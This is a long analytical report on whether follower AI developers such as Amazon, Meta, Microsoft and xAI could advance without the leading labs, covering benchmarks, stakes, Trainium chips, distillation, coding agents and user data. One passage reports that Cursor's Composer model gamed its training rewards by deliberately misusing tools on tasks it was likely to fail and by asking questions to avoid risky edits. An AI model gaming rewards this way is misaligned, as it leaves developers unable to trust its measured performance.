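Amazon released its new flagship model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, and Amazon built it for software engineering and for agents that do office work, emphasizing speed and low cost.

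On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65.4% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Ergo finished about 3.5 times as fast and at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). An average task cost $1.41 with Ergo, which implies about $14 with Opus 5.5.

Whether Ergo is really cheaper depends on what a failure costs. If checking and repairing a failed task costs *F* dollars, the average cost of a task is:

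Ergo: 1.41 + 0.346*F*
Opus 5.5: 14.10 + 0.147*F*

The two are equal when *F* is about $64. Ergo is the better buy for work where mistakes are easy to find and fix, but an hour of a skilled engineer's time can cost more than $64.

Amazon (2026) also published results on the other tests below, all of which it ran itself. The first two use tasks from Amazon's own businesses that it kept out of Ergo's training.

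| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's coding test) | 65.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 | 55.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (very long tasks) | 20.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 | 7.3 |
| DeepSWE (public coding test) | 74.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 61.2 | 70.2 | 6.3 |
| FrontierML (machine learning) | 24.5 | 57.5 | 53.5 | 6.4 |

These scores suggest that Ergo was somewhere between two and seven months behind the best public models when it came out. It beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, on every test in the table, but it lost clearly on four of the five to Opus 5.5, which came out by 22 September. Nova Pro had been much further behind, so Abbeel's group has made a lot of progress.

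Ergo's best result was on the public test DeepSWE, where it beat Opus 5.5 by three points, but it lost to Opus 5.5 by 20 points on Amazon's private coding test. Amazon may have tuned Ergo to DeepSWE, or DeepSWE may no longer distinguish well between the top models. Amazon considers its private tasks more objective, though they may slightly favour Ergo because Amazon also built the model. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on most of the public tests but lost to it on all three of Amazon's.

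Ergo's weak results on long tasks and machine learning matter most in a slowdown, because AI research involves a lot of both. Ergo scored less than half as high as either Claude model on FrontierML, so Amazon's researchers would get much less help from their own model than Anthropic's get from Claude.

### Shares in the labs without rights to their models

By October 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion of a possible $33 billion in Anthropic (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option*, 2026). Anthropic projected in its IPO filing that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google 13.7%. At the IPO price of $83 a share, the two stakes were together worth over $300 billion (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, 2026), which would make Amazon's worth at least $155 billion.

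Amazon gets little control for this money. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon's shares generally carry no votes and that a company called Founder LLC would hold 50.1% of the voting power. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing's exhibits also cap Amazon's stake at 12%. The cap must measure ownership differently from the projected 14.7%. Amazon couldn't outvote Anthropic's founders if they chose to pause, or make them hand over a model.

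Amazon plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. It agreed to pay $15 billion at the end of March 2026 and the other $35 billion when OpenAI either meets certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States. Amazon can pay sooner, but the agreement ends if it hasn't invested the money by the end of 2028, according to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). One milestone is reportedly the achievement of AGI, according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). A long pause at OpenAI could therefore delay or cancel the $35 billion payment, which would cover about 95 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at $370 million each.

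Neither investment is known to include anything like Microsoft's licence. Amazon's deal with OpenAI gives it rights to use and sell OpenAI's products. Amazon told investors that "certain services using OpenAI models" would be available to the company and on its cloud. Foley adds that Amazon Web Services (AWS) became the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for managing teams of AI agents. Amazon says its commercial arrangement with Anthropic mainly involves supplying cloud services and chips.

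Amazon's data centres have to store a model's weights to run it for customers, so Amazon holds copies of some of the best models in the world. But storing a model for its owner doesn't give Amazon permission to train it further or use it to train a rival. The companies haven't published all their terms, so Amazon could have rights that outsiders don't know about, but a licence as valuable as Microsoft's would probably be important enough to disclose to investors.

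Amazon might be able to buy such a licence, since Microsoft's is no longer exclusive. But OpenAI would have little reason to sell one for a model it considered dangerous.

### What Trainium adds

Amazon designs its own AI chips, called Trainium. According to Amazon, they made up more than half of the 2.1 million AI chips it received in the year to March 2026. Trainium makes Amazon less dependent on Nvidia, whose prices include a large profit and whose newest chips are often scarce. But Amazon still planned to deploy more than a million Nvidia chips, starting in 2026.

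Trainium has also given Amazon experience with very large clusters. Amazon reported that Project Rainier, a cluster it opened in 2025, has nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for building and running Claude. A Trainium2 chip is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so at 40% efficiency the whole cluster could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about nine days.

Amazon's engineers learn from running a cluster like this how often chips fail, where data gets held up between them and which calculations run slowly, and they can use this to improve the next chip. xAI lacked some of this knowledge when it tried to train across its sites in Memphis. But Amazon doesn't need to know which data Anthropic chose, how it designed the model or what tasks it used for reinforcement learning to run the cluster, and Anthropic has a strong reason to keep these secret from a competitor. Amazon's experience therefore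 helps more with running a frontier training job than with deciding what to train.

Trainium could even make it harder to invent new methods. Each kind of calculation in a model needs a short program, called a kernel, that tells the chip how to do it efficiently. Nvidia's CUDA software has a huge collection of kernels because researchers have used it for almost two decades. An Amazon researcher who thinks of a new kind of attention may have to write a fast Trainium kernel before testing the idea on a large model. *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) points out that customers who only want to run a finished model depend less on CUDA.

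Ergo is some evidence that Amazon's own researchers can work with Trainium chips. Herrera reports that Amazon used a mix of chips, including Trainium, for post-training, the stages after pretraining. That doesn't show whether Amazon could pretrain a much larger model on Trainium alone. The next generation, Trainium4, is due in the second half of 2027, and Amazon aims to give it ten times the computing power of Trainium3.

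### What Amazon would gain and lose from a slowdown

AWS earned $17.8 billion of Amazon's $28.1 billion operating income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Amazon (2026). It had $578 billion in unfulfilled orders, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍), a Chinese report on Amazon's call with investors. If those orders include all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments, the two labs account for more than 40% of them.

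Anthropic's minimum payments would protect much of this income at first. The greater danger to Amazon is that the labs would sign fewer new contracts while it is spending about $220 billion in a year, mostly on AWS. Its stakes could also lose value. A 20% fall in Anthropic's share price would cut the value of Amazon's holding by about $31 billion, more than Amazon's operating income for the quarter. The shares might not fall, because a lab that kept selling its models during a pause would save the cost of training new ones.

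Amazon could also gain from a slowdown. OpenAI won't start using its two gigawatts of Trainium capacity until 2027. If OpenAI needed less than planned and Amazon released it from part of the contract, Amazon could give its own researchers the chips it hadn't yet handed over.

Owning part of Anthropic gives Amazon little reason not to compete with it. If a dollar of profit moved from Anthropic to Ergo, Amazon would gain the dollar and lose about 15 cents through its stake. It might not lose much cloud revenue either. Amazon sells Claude, GPT, Grok and its own models through its Bedrock service, so a customer who switched from Claude to Ergo there would still pay Amazon for computing power.

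The same arrangement means Amazon doesn't need the best model. Jassy told investors he expected six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, with most companies using several. If he is right, Amazon can make money from Bedrock whichever model is ahead.

A slowdown might make this position more attractive. While new models keep arriving, many customers will pay extra for the latest one. If the best models stopped improving, cheaper models could catch up, and customers would pay more attention to price and speed, which are Ergo's strengths. Amazon could then win a lot of business from the leading labs without advancing the frontier.

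### What Amazon would have to change

To take the lead, Amazon would first have to aim for the most capable model rather than the cheapest good one. Jason Anderson, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Herrera that Amazon had decided its "play is on the cost side and on the efficiency side". Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester said Ergo kept Amazon in the contest but "doesn't leapfrog anyone".

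Amazon would also have to put its own researchers ahead of paying customers. Jassy said that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost immediately. At that rate, Amazon could give Abbeel's group 100,000 chips by reserving just over two weeks of installations. It could supply enough chips for one large training run, but continuous research would need many more.

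Money is a less serious obstacle. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash in the year to September 2026. Matching the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026 would take about 30% of that, although much of OpenAI's compute serves customers. But Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after buying buildings and equipment, was already minus $42.4 billion. To run a frontier programme on OpenAI's scale, Amazon would have to borrow more or build less for customers.

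The research group would be harder to change. It would need people who had trained models larger than Ergo, and enough time to try ideas that might fail. Amazon opened a lab for long-term research and shut it down less than two years later, which could make experienced researchers wary of joining. A slowdown might help Amazon recruit, as it might help Meta, but the two companies would be competing for the same people.

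Amazon would also have to decide whether to keep giving away its model weights. Ergo's licence lets anyone run, modify and redistribute the model, though larger companies need Amazon's agreement before they sell access to it. This suits a company that hopes to sell hosting for the model. But if Amazon released a model more capable than the existing frontier on those terms during a slowdown, other developers, including those in China, could build on it immediately, and Amazon couldn't take it back.

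## How much followers depend on the leading labs

The second-tier developers have made nearly all their progress while other labs were ahead of them. They can train on the outputs of the leading labs' models, use those labs' coding agents in their own research, copy methods that have already worked and hire people who know the methods. In a slowdown they could lose some of this help immediately, while the rest would gradually run out.

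A follower's past scores don't show how much it relies on such help. Suppose the frontier rises by four points between a follower's releases, and each of its new models closes half of the gap to the leaders. The gap after each release will settle at four points, because it grows to eight as the frontier moves and the next model halves it. The follower then gains four points per release, the same as the frontier. A second follower, also four points behind, would have an identical record if it gained four points each time entirely through its own research. But if the leaders stopped, the first would gain two points with its next model, then one, then half a point, and would never pass them. The second would draw level with its next model and take the lead with the one after.

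Real developers are somewhere between these two extremes.

### Training on the leaders' outputs

A developer can distil a model it doesn't own by sending it many questions and tasks, keeping the best answers and training its own model to give similar ones. For programming tasks, it can run automatic tests and keep only the answers that pass. The developer doesn't get the model's probabilities for each possible next word, which Microsoft could record from a copy of OpenAI's weights. The leading labs also often hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so the new model learns less from each answer.

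Even so, a modest number of answers can help a lot at the start of reinforcement learning. If training on a few thousand of Claude's solutions raises a model's success rate on a hard task from one in 10,000 to one in 20, a batch of 100 attempts has a 99% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The developer can then improve the model further with its own reinforcement learning. On tasks that a computer can check, the model may eventually do better than Claude.

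Collecting a leading model's answers is cheap. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text on which Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-1. At $25 per million tokens, the exchanges would cost $800,000.

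xAI is the second-tier developer with the clearest record of distillation. It spent months training its coding models on Claude's outputs, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which summarises an investigation by The Information. In January 2026 xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that Anthropic had cut off the company's access. Some engineers carried on through personal accounts until Anthropic closed those too. Others went through Blackbox AI, a coding service that resells access to models, and Huxiu dates the last known use to mid-May. Anthropic forbids customers to train competing systems on Claude's outputs, as WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) notes.

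xAI had also learned from OpenAI. On 30 April 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a lawyer asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that AI companies generally distil one another, and that xAI had "partly" done so, according to TechRound. He later told the court that it was standard practice to use other AIs "to validate your AI". Validation is a separate kind of dependence. Where no automatic test exists, as with a legal memo or a research plan, a developer can ask a stronger model to grade its own model's attempts and use the grades as rewards.

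Distillation doesn't seem to have done much for xAI by itself. In April, after xAI had spent months training on Claude's outputs, some of its staff still preferred Claude to Grok for coding. The company's results improved sharply only in July, after it began working with Cursor. But Cursor lets programmers choose models from several developers, so its records of their work probably include many answers from Claude and GPT. xAI may have replaced distillation with a way of learning from the leading labs that broke no rules.

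If the leading labs stopped training but kept selling their models, followers could keep distilling them, which means training their own models on the leaders' outputs. The followers' models would approach the level of the leaders' last public models, and distilling would help less as the gap closed. For tasks that no existing model can do, followers would have no worked solutions to start from and no reliable way to grade attempts.

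If the leading labs withdrew their models, followers would immediately lose them as graders but keep any answers they had already collected. They could also buy more answers from third parties. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that labs may find it fairly simple to block direct attempts to copy their models, but not to stop someone from buying third parties' conversations with those models. A developer that expected a withdrawal would have good reason to collect a large number of answers beforehand.

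### Using the leaders' coding agents

A researcher at Meta or Amazon can give Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex a task such as adding a new attention mechanism to a model. The agent edits the code, runs tests, launches a small experiment and reports the result. This help is useful even if the follower never trains its own models on the agent's output.

Many employees of the second-tier developers have preferred these agents to their own companies' tools. In a November 2025 memo, Amazon told its engineers to use its in-house tool, Kiro, and said it didn't plan to support additional outside tools. About 1,500 employees then backed adopting Claude Code in an internal forum, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*. Some pointed out that they had to sell Claude Code to customers but couldn't use it for their own production work. About six months after the memo, Amazon allowed both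 Claude Code and Codex, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*.

Amazon said at the time that 83% of its engineers were using Kiro. But Kiro ran on Claude models, so this figure doesn't show that Amazon had become independent of Anthropic.

Around April 2026, Meta expected to pay Anthropic far more, about $10 billion that year, according to IT之家's *消息称Meta一度预计今年要在Anthropic服务上花100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. That would pay for about 27 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the earlier estimate of $370 million each. Prices then rose, Meta ended an internal contest to use the most tokens, and in June it lowered its spending forecast for all AI use to "billions". Meta had also tested its agent platform Hatch with Anthropic's models, though it planned to launch Hatch with its own.

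Thousands of Microsoft developers used Claude Code until May, when the company began cancelling most of their licences and moving them to its own GitHub Copilot CLI. The Decoder reports that Copilot CLI lacked some of Claude Code's features and had been less popular with staff. Cost was a major reason for the change, and *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) presents it as an example of AI tools costing more than the employees who use them. In October, Meta and Microsoft were still among Anthropic's biggest corporate customers and still trying to reduce their use of Claude, according to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*.

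Most of these people write ordinary software. The licences Microsoft cancelled, for instance, belonged to the division behind Windows and Microsoft 365, and the company hasn't said what its superintelligence team uses. So the figures show that the leaders' agents were better, or at least more popular, but not how much they contributed to the Muse or MAI models.

### Automated research as an advantage

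The leading labs use the same kind of agents to develop their next models. Using ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI found that in October its agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026), up from 23% in March (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026).

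AI agents are much better at some parts of AI development than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed in 75% of those that involved writing complex code to serve models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Anthropic tested something closer to research judgement by asking Claude to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice matched or beat the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

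Measures of activity make AI research look faster than it is. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview increased their output about fourfold, gentic.news reports. But in its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not yet believe AI was doubling the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's research agents run for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person works, but *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this measures running time rather than discoveries or better models.

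A standard formula from computing explains much of the difference. If AI does a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *k*)

With *s* at 0.26 and *k* at 4, research as a whole goes only 1.24 times as fast. Even if Claude's share took no time, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the true figure could be higher, but someone has to check what the agents produce, and many experiments have to wait for chips. In September OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

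Followers can afford to buy this kind of help. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Giving 1,000 researchers the same amount would cost $600 million a year, a small fraction of what Meta once expected to pay Anthropic. The heaviest users at OpenAI used up to $23,000 a day, which would be nearly $6 million a year each.

The models that Meta or Amazon can buy are also improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research and development. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this improvement from METR's tests of publicly available models.

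Followers can't buy the leaders' unreleased models, such as the one that beat Mythos Preview on Anthropic's test of whether a model could replace its researchers. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by about 3.3 percentage points a month between March and October, when it reached 46%. By a rough calculation, a lab using models three months older would have completed about 36% of the tasks in October, so it would have got most of the benefit. The leaders can also train agents on their own code and past experiments, which competitors can't access.

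Followers also need the leaders' permission to use their models. *Grok Bot and Claude* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut xAI off completely in January, but that by October Musk was promising that SpaceX would use whichever model was best for a task, including Claude Opus 5.5.

If the leading labs stopped training new models but kept selling access to existing ones, their advantage in automated research would stop growing, and followers could keep buying the existing agents. A lab with idle chips might even lower its prices. Any previously unreleased model it sold during the pause would give followers better research tools.

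A withdrawal would do much more damage. Every follower would have to rely on its own agents, and Amazon would probably suffer most, since Ergo is especially weak at machine learning. A lab that had paused because it feared automated AI research might keep selling its chatbot but refuse to let other developers use its agents for such research. That restriction would be hard to enforce, because code for a training run looks much like other code.

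### Copying methods and hiring people

Knowing that a method works saves a lot of searching. Suppose a lab has ten plausible ideas, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. The lab will need 5.5 months on average to find the right one. A competitor that learns from a product announcement that five of the ideas are wrong will need an average of three months, and a competitor that reads the full method in a paper will need one month.

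Competitors benefit from knowing that an approach is worth pursuing, even without the details. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining its training method. By January 2025, DeepSeek had built a comparable model and published its own method, which other developers could then use, including Meta when it rebuilt its lab.

If the leading labs slowed down, followers would gradually run out of ideas to copy from them. Withdrawing the leaders' models would make little difference, because followers would still know what had worked. A follower would keep adopting ideas it had already seen, perhaps for as many months as it was behind, and would then have to find its own. It could rely on the leading labs for longer if they kept running small experiments and publishing the results.

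Followers can learn details that the leading labs don't announce by hiring their staff, as Meta did with OpenAI. They can also seek expertise outside those labs, with mixed results. Huxiu reports that early in 2026 Musk told staff he planned to fill xAI's gaps by bringing in the French developer Mistral for pretraining and Cursor for later training stages. Mistral's executives visited xAI in mid-April, but the talks ended within weeks. Devendra Chaplot, an engineer who had helped start Mistral, joined xAI and left after about a month.

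A withdrawal wouldn't affect hiring either, and what a recruit knew would stay current for longer while the leading labs stood still.

### Signs that followers could go first

The second-tier developers have invented methods on which the leading labs now depend. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft found that they could train much deeper neural networks by adding each block's input *x* to its output:

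output = *x* + *f*(*x*)

Microsoft researchers introduced "residual connections", which add the input of each block in a neural network to its output. Each block has to learn only a change to its input, and the training signal can pass straight through the addition to earlier blocks. The designs behind GPT, Claude and Gemini all use these connections. In 2019 Microsoft researchers also showed how to divide a training run's working memory among many chips instead of keeping a full copy on each. In 2020 researchers at Facebook and several universities connected a language model to a searchable collection of documents, and the leading labs now sell products that work this way.

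These examples show that Microsoft and Meta have had researchers who could lead. They are weaker evidence about the present, because they date from when companies published most of their work and come from different research groups from those now building MAI and Muse. Since then, the best-known new ideas in language models have mostly come from the leading labs or from China.

Followers can also learn from China's open-weight models. The best of them have trailed the leading closed models by about four months, and nobody can withdraw copies that have already been downloaded. Having the weights also lets a developer distil these models more efficiently than it could distil Claude. The methods used to train them look efficient too. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the speculative estimate for GPT-5. It came out less than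 six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it.

These models would help some followers more than others. Meta's Muse Spark came out within two weeks of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and scored 3.5 points higher, so Meta had little to gain from imitating Kimi K2.6. Amazon could gain more, because Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on most public tests. But if Anthropic's accusations are right, the Chinese developers also learn from Claude, so they would lose some of that help in the slowdown too. They could replace the leading labs as a source of existing abilities, but less certainly as a source of new ones.

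The followers' own coding agents are a stronger argument for independence. Meta launched its first, Muse Code, on 5 August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent*, 2026). It runs on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 (Campbell, *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent*, 2026). xAI has Grok and Cursor, and Microsoft says MAI Code 2 is nearly as good as one of OpenAI's models from earlier in the autumn. Followers also don't have to invent the software around the model, because OpenAI publishes the code for Codex, which Willison put at 950,933 lines in July.

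An agent can speed up research even if it isn't the best available. If Muse Code is six months behind Claude Code, Meta's researchers would have roughly the help that Anthropic's had six months ago. By OpenAI's figures, agents six months behind would still complete about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks. A follower could then use its agents to build a better model, and use that model to build the next one, without buying anything from a leading lab.

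xAI has also briefly reached the front. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. On an earlier fit of Epoch's index it scored 147.4, a fraction of a point above OpenAI's o3. xAI had run reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining, at a time when developers usually spent much less on it, so it was more than repeating what others had shown. It may have needed a great deal of compute to do so. Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, which beat Grok 4 by 2.6 points a month later. And Musk's testimony leaves open whether OpenAI's outputs were part of Grok 4's training.

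The following year is the closest available test of how fast a follower moves once it has caught up. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.6, xAI advanced at only about 0.6 of the frontier's pace. Losing so many researchers must explain some of this. But xAI also had stronger models to learn from for nearly all of that year and used them, which it couldn't do if it were in front during a pause. The worked example's assumption that a follower drops to half pace after passing the leaders is therefore reasonable for xAI, and could even overstate its speed. A company that kept its staff might do better, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can't yet be measured this way because none of them has had a language model at the front.

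## Data and distribution

A follower that could no longer learn from the leading labs' models would still have its own data and users. Some observers consider these the main strength of the big technology companies. For example, PYMNTS' *Meta Builds Personal AI Around User Data* argued in April 2026 that Meta's biggest advantage was its distribution and data, not its model.

*Distribution* is ready access to users. Meta can put a new AI feature in front of the 3.64 billion people who use its apps every day, whether or not the model behind it is good.

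Data can improve a model's general capability or only a particular product. Textbooks, computer programs and records of people solving hard problems help a model with tasks it has never seen. A record of one person's calendar and purchases helps an assistant serve that person, but it won't help the model prove a theorem. Meta makes a similar distinction about its own training data, saying it relies on public and licensed data for "general intelligence" and on people's interactions with its AI to improve features.

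### What each company may train on

Meta trains on what adults post publicly on Facebook and Instagram, including comments, photos, videos and old posts. It paused its plan to do this in the European Union in June 2024 after the regulator raised concerns, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI*, and went ahead in May 2025. Users there can object, but the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) warns that an objection affects only future training, because nobody can yet remove a post's influence from a finished model.

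Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) says the company will not train on private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with Meta's AI.

Even if Meta's average daily user wrote only 20 tokens of public text a day, the company would still collect about 27 trillion tokens a year, close to the 30 trillion Microsoft used to pretrain MAI-Base-1. But birthday greetings and short comments contain much less reasoning than scientific papers or computer code.

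xAI has posts, images and video from X, and people's conversations with Grok. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a document that EU law requires, lists all of these and adds "anonymized Cursor workflow data" for Grok 4.6. xAI leaves out X users who have opted out. Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* reported in 2024 that X had permanently given up training on those posts, but the 2026 document mentions only the opt-out, so it isn't clear how much of that commitment still applies.

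xAI's parent company also has decades of engineering records. In August Musk said that Grok 4.7 would get additional training on a huge collection of SpaceX data, Axios reported. SpaceX needs no user's consent for this, although US export controls on rocket technology may limit what it can put into a model that it sells abroad.

Microsoft owns GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Competitors can train on the public code too, so Microsoft's advantage is its record of how people use GitHub Copilot. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on prompts, suggestions and feedback from individual users who don't opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) excludes business accounts and code stored in private repositories. GitHub can share the data with Microsoft but not with outside model developers, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot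 interaction data to train AI models*.

Microsoft's office software holds an even richer record of professional work, including spreadsheets, contracts and email. But Microsoft has told business customers that it doesn't train its general models on their documents or their conversations with the office version of Copilot. Breaking that promise could lose it business worth far more than the data.

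Amazon has a similar problem with its cloud customers. AWS's *Amazon Model Training & Privacy* rules out training Amazon's models on customers' prompts and the models' answers unless the customers consent. Amazon's use of shopping records and conversations with its voice assistant, Alexa, is less clear. In the Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon lists licensing, web crawling, synthetic data and human annotation as its sources for the Nova models, and doesn't list data from its existing products. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that grades the EU documents, gave the user-data part of Amazon's document zero for clarity (AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026)).

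Amazon also has to be careful with recordings from people's homes. According to the privacy group EPIC, the US Federal Trade Commission charged it in 2023 with preventing parents from deleting their children's Alexa records and with mishandling videos from its Ring cameras.

All four companies can use their own employees' work much more freely. Meta has assigned thousands of engineers to write training tasks, and GitHub tested its new approach on data from Microsoft staff before extending it to the public.

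The leading labs also have user data. *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares the EU documents and finds that Meta, OpenAI and xAI all report using every category of data on the form, including user data. All three also report more than 10 trillion tokens of text, but that is the form's highest range and has no upper limit, so it also includes a small open model with three billion parameters. The documents are a poor guide to how much useful data each company has, and AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found most of them vague and incomplete.

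### How use can become training

When an agent works for a user, its developer can record the request, each step the agent took and what the user did with the result. The developer can then use these records to set rewards in reinforcement learning, for example by giving a higher reward when a programmer keeps the agent's code than when the programmer deletes it or complains.

Cursor does this with Composer, its own coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, turns their responses into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters. It then tests the new version to check that it isn't worse, and releases it.

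Speed matters because the method works best when the data comes from the same model that is being trained. A developer therefore needs people using its own model. Records of people using Claude through Cursor could help train Grok, but they are less suitable for this kind of training than records of people using Grok.

The measured gains were small. In a comparison of versions of Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Both gains are in a coding product, and Jackson and colleagues don't test whether the model also got better at anything else.

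Models also learned to exploit the rewards. At first, Cursor discarded attempts in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one loses 1 and a question scores 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so the model does better by asking. Cursor changed the rewards after noticing that Composer was editing less and less.

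A developer can train this way with fewer than a billion users. If users kept 80% of the old version's edits, a standard test would need roughly 7,700 edits from each version to reliably detect a 2.28% improvement. A popular coding tool can collect that many quickly.

A service with more users collects data on rare tasks faster. If one user in 100,000 asks for a certain kind of circuit design each day, a service with 10 million daily users sees 100 attempts a day and needs 77 days to collect 7,700. A service with a billion daily users needs less than a day. A large user base also helps with longer tasks, because an agent that works for hours gets feedback only once, at the end. Jackson and colleagues expect such feedback to be rarer but clearer, since the user judges a complete result.

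### How many people use the models

Meta's newest source of such records is Muse, a personal agent that can send email, make purchases and book travel. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October 2026. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports that reaching that number took a month and a half.

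Fewer people use Muse regularly. Zuckerberg told analysts that about 25% of the people who had set up Muse were using it every day, which would be about 2.5 million people, according to a Ukrainian report (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*). A few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data (The Information, *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*).

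The leading labs' consumer products have many more users. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and Google reported 650 million monthly Gemini app users. Muse's 3 million weekly users are less than half a percent of ChatGPT's total from a year earlier, though Muse was new and available in only a few places. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers, so counting consumers would understate how much work people do with Claude.

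Meta could close some of this gap quickly because it can offer Muse inside WhatsApp. But its AI has had a huge audience before, and that didn't lead to a frontier model. In May 2025, weeks after Llama 4 came out, Zuckerberg said a billion people a month were using the company's older assistant, Meta AI. Amazon had sold hundreds of millions of Alexa devices before it released its first Nova models, which were still far behind the frontier.

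Muse may also give Meta less training data than one would expect from its number of users. Meta lets users opt out of training and has announced a version that encrypts their data with a key only they hold (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). Meta couldn't read those conversations or train on them. Some of what Muse learns will also improve only the product. According to Booth's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), Muse maps its users and their contacts and shares anonymised insights across its system.

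### The lab with the least data

If proprietary data were decisive, the companies with the most of it should have the best models. In early 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch ranked five labs on several measures, with 1 as the best:

| Lab | Models | Data | Compute | Talent | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
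| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranks Anthropic first for models but last for data, and Meta last for models but second for data. It calls this "pretty strong evidence that data matters less than people think".

FutureSearch's rankings are weak evidence of how much data and talent matter. The rank correlation between labs' data and their models is −0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Without Anthropic it is +0.4, so the result depends on a single lab. The correlation between talent and models is 0.8, but the rankings are personal judgements, and people can easily overrate the staff of a lab that has just released an excellent model.

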